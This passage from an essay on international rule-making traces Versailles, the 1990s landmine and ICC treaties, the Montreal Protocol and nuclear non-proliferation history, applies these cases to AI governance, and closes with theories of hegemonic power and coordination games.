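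Germany took no part in drafting the 1919 treaty. Its delegates received the terms on 7 May, could object only in writing and won few changes. They signed on 28 June under threat of invasion. The victors quarrelled too, and Italy's prime minister, Orlando, walked out for almost two weeks, but none of them needed Germany as an ally against another victor.

Japan was one of the five great powers at Paris, but it failed to get a statement on equality into the Covenant, the League's founding text. By April it was asking only for the preamble to endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. On 11 April, eleven of the seventeen drafting commission members present voted in favour, including the French and Italian delegates. Wilson, who was in the chair, ruled that the proposal had failed because of strong opposition, although the commission had settled other questions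 by majority. The main resistance came from the British Empire delegation, where Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, was defending his country's ban on Asian immigration. Wilson also had to consider senators from the American West and South.

Japan did get territory. At the end of April the leaders awarded it Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, because Italy had just left and they feared that Japan would leave too. China, which had been on the winning side, refused to sign the treaty, but this did not change the award. Japan's threat to leave gave it strong leverage in bargaining over land, but had not been enough to establish a principle that Britain's dominions and American voters disliked.

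The United States then stayed out of the League. Under Article 10 of the Covenant, members agreed to protect one another's territory against aggression. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge wanted to add reservations, including one that would have let Congress decide on any use of American forces. Wilson told his supporters to vote against that version. The Senate's last vote on the treaty, on 19 March 1920, was 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

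By then the League had been operating for two months. The Treaty of Versailles took effect once Germany and any three of the principal victors had ratified it, so the Senate could keep the United States out of the League but could not stop it from starting. The later UN Charter could not take effect without US ratification. The absence of the United States weakened the League. When the League imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, it left out oil, partly because its members expected American companies to supply whatever they withheld.

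It is not obvious that the United States was the strongest state in 1919. In *Pushing Restraint*, a review of Ikenberry's book on post-war settlements, the historian J. M. Roberts (2001) points out that demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight, when the peace talks had hardly begun. The United States was left with mostly economic strength, which Wilson could not commit without the Senate.

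### The 1990s

According to *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), the collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with a larger economic and military lead over its nearest rival than any leading state had held in three centuries. If military strength were enough to set rules, the 1990s should provide the best examples.

Talks on landmines in 1996 followed the usual consensus procedure, which let any state block a ban, and produced only tighter restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria prepared the draft, and a coalition of campaign groups lobbied for it. At the final negotiations in Oslo, in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no single government could block the text. The American delegation asked for an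 exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and an exemption for mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December, including Britain and France but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

The absences matter because a ban changes little if it binds only states that seldom lay mines. More than 160 states did join the treaty, many of which had used mines or still had stockpiles to destroy. But whether members stay can depend on how their neighbours behave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

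Delegates in Rome adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Nobody recorded how each country voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against. The United States had wanted the Security Council to control which cases the court could hear, which would have extended the veto to prosecutions. The conference instead let the Council halt a case for twelve months at a time. Halting a case takes a resolution, so no permanent member can stop a prosecution alone, and any of them can veto an attempt to stop one. The court can also try citizens of countries that never joined, if the crime took place on a member's territory.

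The United States has since tried to protect itself from this rule. A 2002 law authorises the president to use force to free Americans the court detains. About a hundred governments signed agreements not to hand Americans over. In 2002 the Security Council exempted peacekeepers from non-member states for a year and renewed the exemption once, but in 2004 the United States lacked the votes to renew it again. It has also imposed financial sanctions on the court's officials. These measures have made prosecution of Americans unlikely, but other states wrote the rule, and about 125 of them have joined the court.

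The United States did shape other rules in the same years. The 1994 agreement that set up the World Trade Organization included patent rules that American companies had sought and many poorer countries disliked. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, the GATT, so a country that rejected the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The pressure came from the size of those markets, so the European Community, which had no army, could apply it too.

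| | Vienna settlement (1815) | Versailles and the League (1919) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Rome Statute (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | Four victors, then France | The United States, Britain and France above all | Austria and Canada, with other middle and small powers | A conference of some 160 states |
| Who could block | Any of the five great powers; on rivers, any riverside state | Each of the main victors, in practice; not the US Senate | No single state | No single state |
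| Who was exempt | Great powers, in practice, when they agreed among themselves | The victors, from disarmament and reparations | Only states that stayed out | States that stayed out, in part |
| Who enforced | The great powers' armies | Member states, unwillingly | Members' reports and public pressure | Member states, by making arrests |
| Who could afford to stay outside | Spain, until 1817, without affecting the result | The United States | The United States, Russia, China and others | The United States, China, Russia and others |
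| How long it lasted | No war between great powers until 1854; the Rhine commission still exists | About twenty years | In force since 1999 | In force since 2002 |

The 1945 settlement looks unusual beside these cases. It is the only one in which the strongest state helped write the rules, joined the resulting organisation and kept a veto over changes to it, and in which nearly every other state eventually joined too.

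### The trouble with a handful of cases

Ikenberry names 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as years in which winning states had extraordinary opportunities to remake international order. These five cases are a small sample, and they are not random, because historians remember these wars partly for the famous settlements that followed. The list is therefore weak evidence of how often victory produces no rules.

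Roberts asks why Ikenberry leaves out 1856 and 1878, when the great powers met to settle the affairs of the Ottoman Empire. The 1878 settlement is a poor fit for the usual claim that the victor in a war sets the rules. Russia defeated Turkey and dictated a peace, but the other powers made it submit its terms to a congress in Berlin, which revised them in what *The European Concert in the Eastern Question* calls "the general interest of Europe". Austria-Hungary and Britain both gained territory to administer, though neither had fought in the war. The leading military powers set the rules in 1878, rather than the country that had won the war.

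Roberts also doubts that a "leading state" of 1815 has enough in common with one of 1945 for the comparison to mean much. This is a good reason not to treat the cases as repeated trials of one experiment, though it goes too far if it rules out comparison altogether.

A harder problem is that the possible causes occur together. A great war leaves the winners stronger and the losers unable to object. It also wrecks the old institutions and exhausts the public, and any of these might explain why new rules follow. The closest to a controlled comparison is the United States in 1919 and in 1945. Both times it was the richest victor and its president wanted a world organisation. The Senate rejected the League of Nations but approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. Roosevelt had put senators from both parties on the delegation to San Francisco, and the American veto eased the fear of being dragged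 into war. But the country had also just fought a second world war, and the Soviet Union was now a rival. Two cases are too few to separate these influences, but they do establish that strength without support at home was not enough.

The cases from the 1990s have the opposite bias, because they are well known as American defeats. They show that other states can adopt a major rule without the strongest state, but not how often that happens.

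### Must there be a crisis?

Chesterman also supports his claim that major institutional change requires a crisis with the example of the taboo on chemical weapons, which owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. By contrast, he warns that governments still find it difficult to act on climate change, a slow-moving danger, even though scientists broadly agree about it.

His own exception is the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which filters ultraviolet light, was thinning sharply each spring. Two dozen governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were the cause. The United States had pushed for an eventual cut of up to 95 per cent in CFC use but settled for half. In 1990 the members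 agreed to phase CFCs out completely, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Large users of these chemicals could therefore block it, whatever their military strength. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch, after which China and India joined. Agreement was also easier because a few companies made most CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

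Whether the Montreal Protocol contradicts Chesterman's claim depends on what counts as a crisis. If one alarming discovery, such as the ozone hole, is enough, almost any rule will have a crisis behind it, and almost nothing could disprove the claim. If "crisis" means war or the collapse of institutions, the protocol is a clear counterexample for rules on a single subject. It is a weaker one for the institutions of world order, which Chesterman has in mind, because it left relations among the great powers unchanged.

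The law of the sea is a broader example of rules made without a war. Governments negotiated for nine years and in 1982 adopted a convention covering most uses of the oceans, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because of the rules on seabed mining. In 1994 other states rewrote those rules largely to meet American objections, but the United States still has not ratified the convention. States can therefore agree on broad rules without a war, but it takes a long time, and a powerful state can win changes without joining.

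A crisis doesn't guarantee new rules either. In 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, 66 countries met in London to stabilise currencies and revive trade. Roosevelt rejected the currency plan during the conference, and the delegates left without agreeing on anything important. On this evidence, a crisis makes large institutional change more likely and faster, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

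### If AI shifts power in peacetime

A state that pulled ahead through AI, without a war, could not impose a finished treaty on its rivals, as the victors did on Germany in 1919. Some of those rivals would have a veto in the UN Security Council. Its position would be closer to the United States' position in the 1990s than in 1945. It could probably stay out of rules it disliked and protect its citizens and companies from them. To set rules for other states, it would need their consent or control of something they could not do without.

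In the trade talks of 1994, the United States and Europe made access to their markets conditional on accepting their rules. If other countries depended on one state's chips and models, that state could set the same condition on access to them, but only while buyers had no good alternative supplier. AI meets some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol, since few companies make the most advanced chips and models, but those companies have no harmless substitute to sell instead. Governments also disagree about the danger. Chesterman describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which there is no consensus, and even less willingness to coordinate than on climate.

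A peacetime lead in AI could still produce a settlement like that of 1945 if AI itself caused a crisis. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, fears about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were beginning to change the prospects for limits on uncontrollable AI. A serious accident or attack would change them much more. The states with the strongest AI at that moment would have the best chance to write the rules, provided they could agree. The four victors at Vienna could not agree, and within four months they had to include France, which they had just defeated, in their negotiations.

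## Nuclear weapons and the rules their owners wrote

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it could not get the Soviet Union to accept its rules for them. By 1968 both countries had large arsenals, and together they wrote a treaty that nearly every other state eventually joined. This is the closest precedent for AI because a few states got a powerful new technology first and then tried to make rules about it.

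### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada. The American proposal to the commission grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a State Department study that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a reactor makes plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at intentions. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors could then treat any enrichment plant run by a government as a violation, whatever its purpose.

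The report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added the punishment. In the version he read to the commission on 14 June 1946, the authority would control atomic energy from the mine onward and send inspectors, as the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* describes. No state could veto punishment for its own violations.

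The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the American plan, the United States would reduce its stockpile in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*). The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and that the Security Council veto stay. The United States would have lost its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

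Soviet delegates also objected that the United States could count on a majority in the proposed authority, which would make it an American trust in practice. Giving up the veto would have undone the bargain the Soviet Union had struck at Yalta a year earlier. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought the punishment clause added nothing and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. But a gentler plan might have failed too. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

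By December, according to Time's *Atomic Age: The Inflexibles*, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate decision. But all five voted with him on 30 December, when the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet veto stopped it, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

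American officials tried to overcome this obstacle. A State Department telegram of June 1948 proposed taking the commission's reports to the General Assembly if the Council was blocked. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the reports that month, and in November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The United Nations record of the debate shows that one opponent correctly predicted that a huge majority would adopt the proposal and that the deadlock would continue.

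The American monopoly on the bomb gave the United States little leverage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, was sending its soldiers home, and never threatened to use the bombs to force acceptance of the Baruch Plan. Australia had given way at San Francisco because it needed the UN more than the great powers needed Australia, but the Soviet Union needed nothing that the plan offered, since its spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had thought it might take twenty years to catch up, partly because he believed that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium ore.

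### The treaty of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began as an Irish idea, which the UN General Assembly supported unanimously in 1961. An eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly, negotiated the treaty. For several years the two disagreed about an American plan to share a nuclear fleet with allies, which the Soviet government feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. After the Americans dropped the plan, the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts on 24 August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

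Under the treaty's main rule, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or receive them, and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states had founded in 1957 to promote and monitor civilian nuclear technology. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

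This date separated the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from every other country. France and China gained the status of nuclear-weapon states without helping to write the treaty, and neither joined until 1992. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve under Article VIII. The UN Charter protects the permanent members' veto in much the same way.

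Other states could not change who was exempt, but they did raise the price of their agreement:

- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises members access to the technology.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The first drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico led the effort to make it a duty. India and Sweden wanted specific steps, such as a ban on testing, but the two powers accepted no list and no deadline.
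- Article X limited the treaty's first term to 25 years, after which the members would decide by majority how long to extend it. The first drafts had no time limit, which Italy in particular opposed.

West Germany and Japan also complained that inspections would burden their industries but not those of their competitors. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspectors, though the treaty did not require them to. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it.

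The United States failed to set international rules for nuclear weapons in 1946, but it succeeded together with the Soviet Union in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to keep the bomb from spreading further. Both superpowers could also press their allies. In the mid-1970s, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance.

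The 25-year limit gave the other members a second chance to bargain. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear-weapon states promised to conclude a complete test ban by 1996 and to support a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Members without nuclear weapons gave up the expiry date, so they can no longer threaten to let the original treaty lapse.

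In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The NPT probably helped keep the number down, but so did American and Soviet guarantees to protect allies and the cost of a weapons programme, and the effects of these causes are hard to separate.

### Rules among the sellers

Countries that export nuclear technology have also made rules without a treaty. In the early 1970s a group of exporters known as the Zangger Committee began to list the goods that members should sell only under inspection. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada met in London to set stricter conditions. France had not joined the NPT, so a group outside the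 treaty was a convenient way to include it. The London group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

The group's guidelines have no legal force until members put them into their national export laws. A country that wants to buy a reactor must then meet the conditions, whether or not it had any say in them. In 1992 the group decided to sell major nuclear items only to countries that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. Many developing countries regard such limits as a breach of the promise in Article IV, but they cannot vote the guidelines down. For a buyer without its own nuclear industry, the guidelines work almost like binding rules.

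The United States later wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception to its export rules for India, which it had come to see as a partner. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted it but gave way in September 2008 after heavy American pressure. India can now import reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. China has used the same consensus rule to prevent India from joining the group.

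Controls of this kind work only while every supplier takes part. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. He helped Pakistan build a bomb and later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network bought parts from firms in several countries, some of whose governments belonged to the suppliers' group.

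### Staying outside, and leaving

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. India has long objected that the treaty permanently divides the world into states that may have the bomb and states that may not. By refusing to join, it lost most foreign nuclear trade for over thirty years, which a large country with its own scientists could bear. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, but then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

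A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea is the only state to have announced its departure, in January 2003, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and made them much stricter over the next eleven years, but North Korea kept its weapons. The permanent members have since disagreed over the issue, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

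Iran may follow North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its MPs were debating an exit in November 2026 (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

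Many states without nuclear weapons wrote a stricter rule instead of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess or threaten to use them. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none could have blocked the treaty, because adoption required only a two-thirds majority. It took effect in January 2021.

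The nuclear ban treaty's membership has grown to 101 states, counting those that have signed but not yet ratified, according to a campaigners' statement in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence and calls on all other states to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The members also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

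The nuclear ban, like the landmine ban, is a rule that other states adopted although the strongest powers opposed it. Many countries that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy, but no member of the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty has not yet removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after 2026

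The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia in 2022. The immediate cause in 2026 was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to submit the draft for a decision. Because these conferences work by consensus, Iran had the same power to block agreement as the states that wrote the treaty.

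The nuclear-weapon states had already used that power on the draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific steps towards disarmament. Early versions included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The final version omitted this principle, along with language on renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons and on replacing New START, the expired treaty that had limited American and Russian arsenals (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). But a large majority kept a call to ratify the test ban in the text against American wishes.

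Observers disagree about how much the review conference's failure matters. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees it as a deadlock over one regional dispute and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Elbahtimy (2026), who watched the last day in New York, argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the damage is deeper. On this account, a treaty depends on its members' continued political support, and even the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the weakened draft.

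The treaty still binds its 191 members, inspections do not depend on a conference document, and the next review will be in 2031. An Iranian withdrawal would test the treaty more seriously than the lack of a document, especially if other countries in the region then reconsidered their own promises.

| | Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Ban treaty |
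|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | The United States | The United States and the Soviet Union; others added articles | Exporting countries | States without nuclear weapons |
| Who could block | The Soviet Union, in the Security Council | The two drafters; each nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, on amendments | Any member | No single state |
| Who was exempt | The United States, until the last stage | Five states, from the ban on having the weapons | India since 2008, from full inspection | Only states that stayed outside |
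| Who enforced | An international authority, with no veto over punishment | IAEA inspectors; the Security Council, subject to the veto | Members, through their export laws | Members, mainly by reporting and public pressure |
| Who could afford to stay outside | The Soviet Union | India, Israel and Pakistan, at a cost; North Korea after leaving | Countries with their own technology or a secret supplier | All nine nuclear-armed states |

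### How far the comparison with AI holds

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general soon supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) write in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. They expect several overlapping bodies instead, because AI raises too many separate problems for one institution to handle. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the limits of the model.

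The most common objection is that inspectors can find uranium but not software. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors weigh the material, check the results against the owner's records and seal the containers. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and its developer can publish it for anyone to download.

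Many scholars therefore want to control chips, which are physical objects with few makers. In an early comparison of AI with the Baruch Plan, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described hardware as expensive and fixed in place, and software as cheap and mobile. Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it is with a nuclear one if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, also included in the review, support controls on computing power but admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Chip controls are also less effective once a model has leaked, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

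The nuclear record makes this difference look smaller, because nuclear knowledge spread too, through designs stolen by Soviet spies and Khan. Controlling materials worked better than guarding designs, but Groves had relied on a uranium shortage that did not exist. A government that counts on its rivals' lack of chips could make the same mistake.

A second objection is that states built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI. In 1946 the American government owned its bombs and employed or contracted the people who understood them, but today an official who wants to know what a frontier model can do usually has to ask the company that made it. Still, private ownership does not by itself prevent a treaty. Private firms own many nuclear power plants, and NPT members without nuclear weapons must still open the plants on their territory to inspectors. The harder problem may be that AI is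 useful for nearly everything. The NPT can forbid bombs and permit power stations, but the same AI model may write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in an enemy's network.

Hiroshima showed the world what an atomic bomb does to a city. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments try to make rules for it. AI has advanced through many smaller steps, and governments still disagree about how dangerous it is. The shock of 1945 did widen what politicians were willing to consider, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. A clear demonstration of danger may help, but it was not enough after 1945. The scheme of 1946 failed while memories of Hiroshima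 were fresh, and the successful treaty came 23 years after the bombing.

The lack of a sharp threshold could be just as troublesome for anyone drafting an NPT for AI. A nuclear explosion is hard to fake and easy to date, so the drafters of 1967 could define the exempt states in one sentence. Nobody has an equally clear test for a dangerous AI model. A treaty could set the threshold by training compute, but developers keep getting the same performance with less. Its members would have to revise the limit repeatedly, and each revision would reopen the question of who is exempt.

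Hatz accepts most of these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, because it also helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. On the question of who sets the rules, nuclear bargaining may be a better guide to AI than nuclear inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Some AI proposals try to avoid this by copying the NPT's exchange of restraint for benefits. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a group of countries would regulate its own frontier models, share the gains widely and withhold chips from states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who propose their own extension of the NPT, warn that such a club could deepen the division between states, as critics say the NPT has done. The draft treaty on superintelligence described in the first section would likewise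 start with the United States and China in charge.

An AI treaty modelled on the 1968 NPT would need two leading powers that fear each other's progress and also want to stop others from catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that this fear could come from each side's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is untested, and a state might not know whether its sabotage had worked. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be. The United States and the Soviet Union took 22 years to get from Baruch's speech to the NPT, and in that time they came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

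## Theories of how power becomes rules

The failure of the Baruch Plan showed that powerful states cannot always turn their strength into rules. Political scientists disagree about what determines whether they succeed, and especially about why weaker states accept the rules. Cases less clear-cut than the settlement of 1945, such as the Baruch Plan and the 1994 trade agreement, are the most useful for choosing between their theories.

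### Gilpin: war and a new leader

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argues that states build an international system to serve their interests, so its rules at first favor whoever was strongest when it was built. The system is stable while no powerful state expects to gain from changing it. But states gain military, economic and technological strength at different rates, and rules and borders change more slowly. Eventually a rising state expects to gain more than it would lose by trying to change the system. Meanwhile, the cost of defending the system grows faster than the leading state's ability to pay for it.

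The two sides can adjust peacefully, but Gilpin finds that the main means of adjustment has been *hegemonic war*, a war that determines which state or states will govern the system. The winners then rewrite the rules. Weaker states obey mainly because the winner has shown that it can enforce its will. They may also value the security or trade it provides, or share its ideology or religion, but Gilpin thinks these motives are usually weak.

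Gilpin's later article, *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), traces the idea to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Sparta led Greece while wealth came from farming and power from land armies. Ships, trade and city walls then favoured Athens, and Sparta did not adapt, partly because it feared a revolt by its slaves. The Spartans came to believe that Athens would keep growing stronger and that they should fight while they still had an advantage. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but the Spartans' belief was enough to bring on the war.

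Gilpin admits that the theory cannot predict when such a war will come, who will start it or who will benefit. The war between Athens and Sparta, for example, exhausted both and opened the way for Macedon. Without such predictions, the theory is hard to refute. Gilpin also knows of no dominant state that willingly ceded its dominance to a rising one to avoid war, a claim that is easier to check. Britain seems to be an exception, since the United States replaced it without fighting it. A defender of the theory can reply that Britain lost its position through two wars with Germany, and that its earlier concessions to other rivals were meant to preserve the existing system.

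Nuclear weapons are a bigger difficulty, because a war between nuclear powers might leave no winner able to write rules. Gilpin accepts that they make such a war ruinous but doubts that they have ended the rivalry that leads to it. Each superpower still feared that the other would make a technological breakthrough, as the reaction to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s showed. If war was the usual way to replace old rules and is now too dangerous, those rules may long outlast the balance of power that produced them.

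### Ikenberry: what a victor does with a windfall

Gilpin's theory does not easily explain why a victor would limit its own power, as the United States did to some extent after 1945. Ikenberry describes victory as a "windfall" of power. In his account, the winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that they will accept for a long time. If it builds such an order, the winner gives up some freedom now, and in return the others commit to rules that will still favour it when it is weaker.

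Ikenberry compares this bargain to a constitution. The loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner's power has limits and the loser may win the next election. Weaker states likewise need to believe that the leader will neither dominate nor abandon them. Otherwise they would do better to wait until the leader declines and then ask for better terms.

Whether the bargain is possible depends on unequal power and democracy. A much stronger state has more to offer, and its partners have more reason to want a promise of restraint. Democracy helps because foreign governments can watch a democracy make its decisions and argue their case to its officials. Ikenberry thinks a lack of democracy hindered Britain's plans in 1815. The proposed general guarantee of security failed mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments, and Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric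 foreign policy was the clearest example. In 1945 the power gap was wider and the main Western states were democracies.

The settlement of 1919 fits this theory poorly, since the leading victors were mostly democracies and a bargain still failed. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. That may be right, and the theory concerns what states can do, not what they will do. But there are only three main cases, so excusing one because of a leader's personality removes much of the evidence.

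The UN Charter also fits Ikenberry's theory imperfectly. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful states write safeguards such as veto rights into founding treaties to win the support of weaker ones. The 1815 unanimity rule for river tolls protected small states this way, but the Security Council veto protects the strongest. The theory better fits NATO and the other institutions that linked the industrial democracies, where Ikenberry finds the clearest evidence for it.

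The leader may also come to regret its restraint. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) argues that a leader has to give up control to bring more states in. This helps explain why the United States now contests inclusive institutions it helped build and prefers more exclusive ones, particularly in trade. Democracy made American promises credible for decades, but *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) describes the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the post-1945 order.

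### Krasner: which rule to choose

Stephen Krasner studied international rules for broadcasting, radio frequencies, telephones and satellites. He found that governments' main difficulty was often choosing among several rules that would each benefit every country, but some countries more than others. Game theorists call this a coordination game with mixed motives. Jost's *Battle of Sexes Games* illustrates it with payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, which also work for two states choosing a technical standard. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

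| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both states use the same standard, neither gains by switching alone. When both use A's standard, for example, B's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it switched. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs do not determine which one the states will reach.

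Holding out is risky. In the game's third equilibrium, each state chooses at random, picking its own standard three-quarters of the time. The two choices then match only three times in eight, and each state gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get by giving way.

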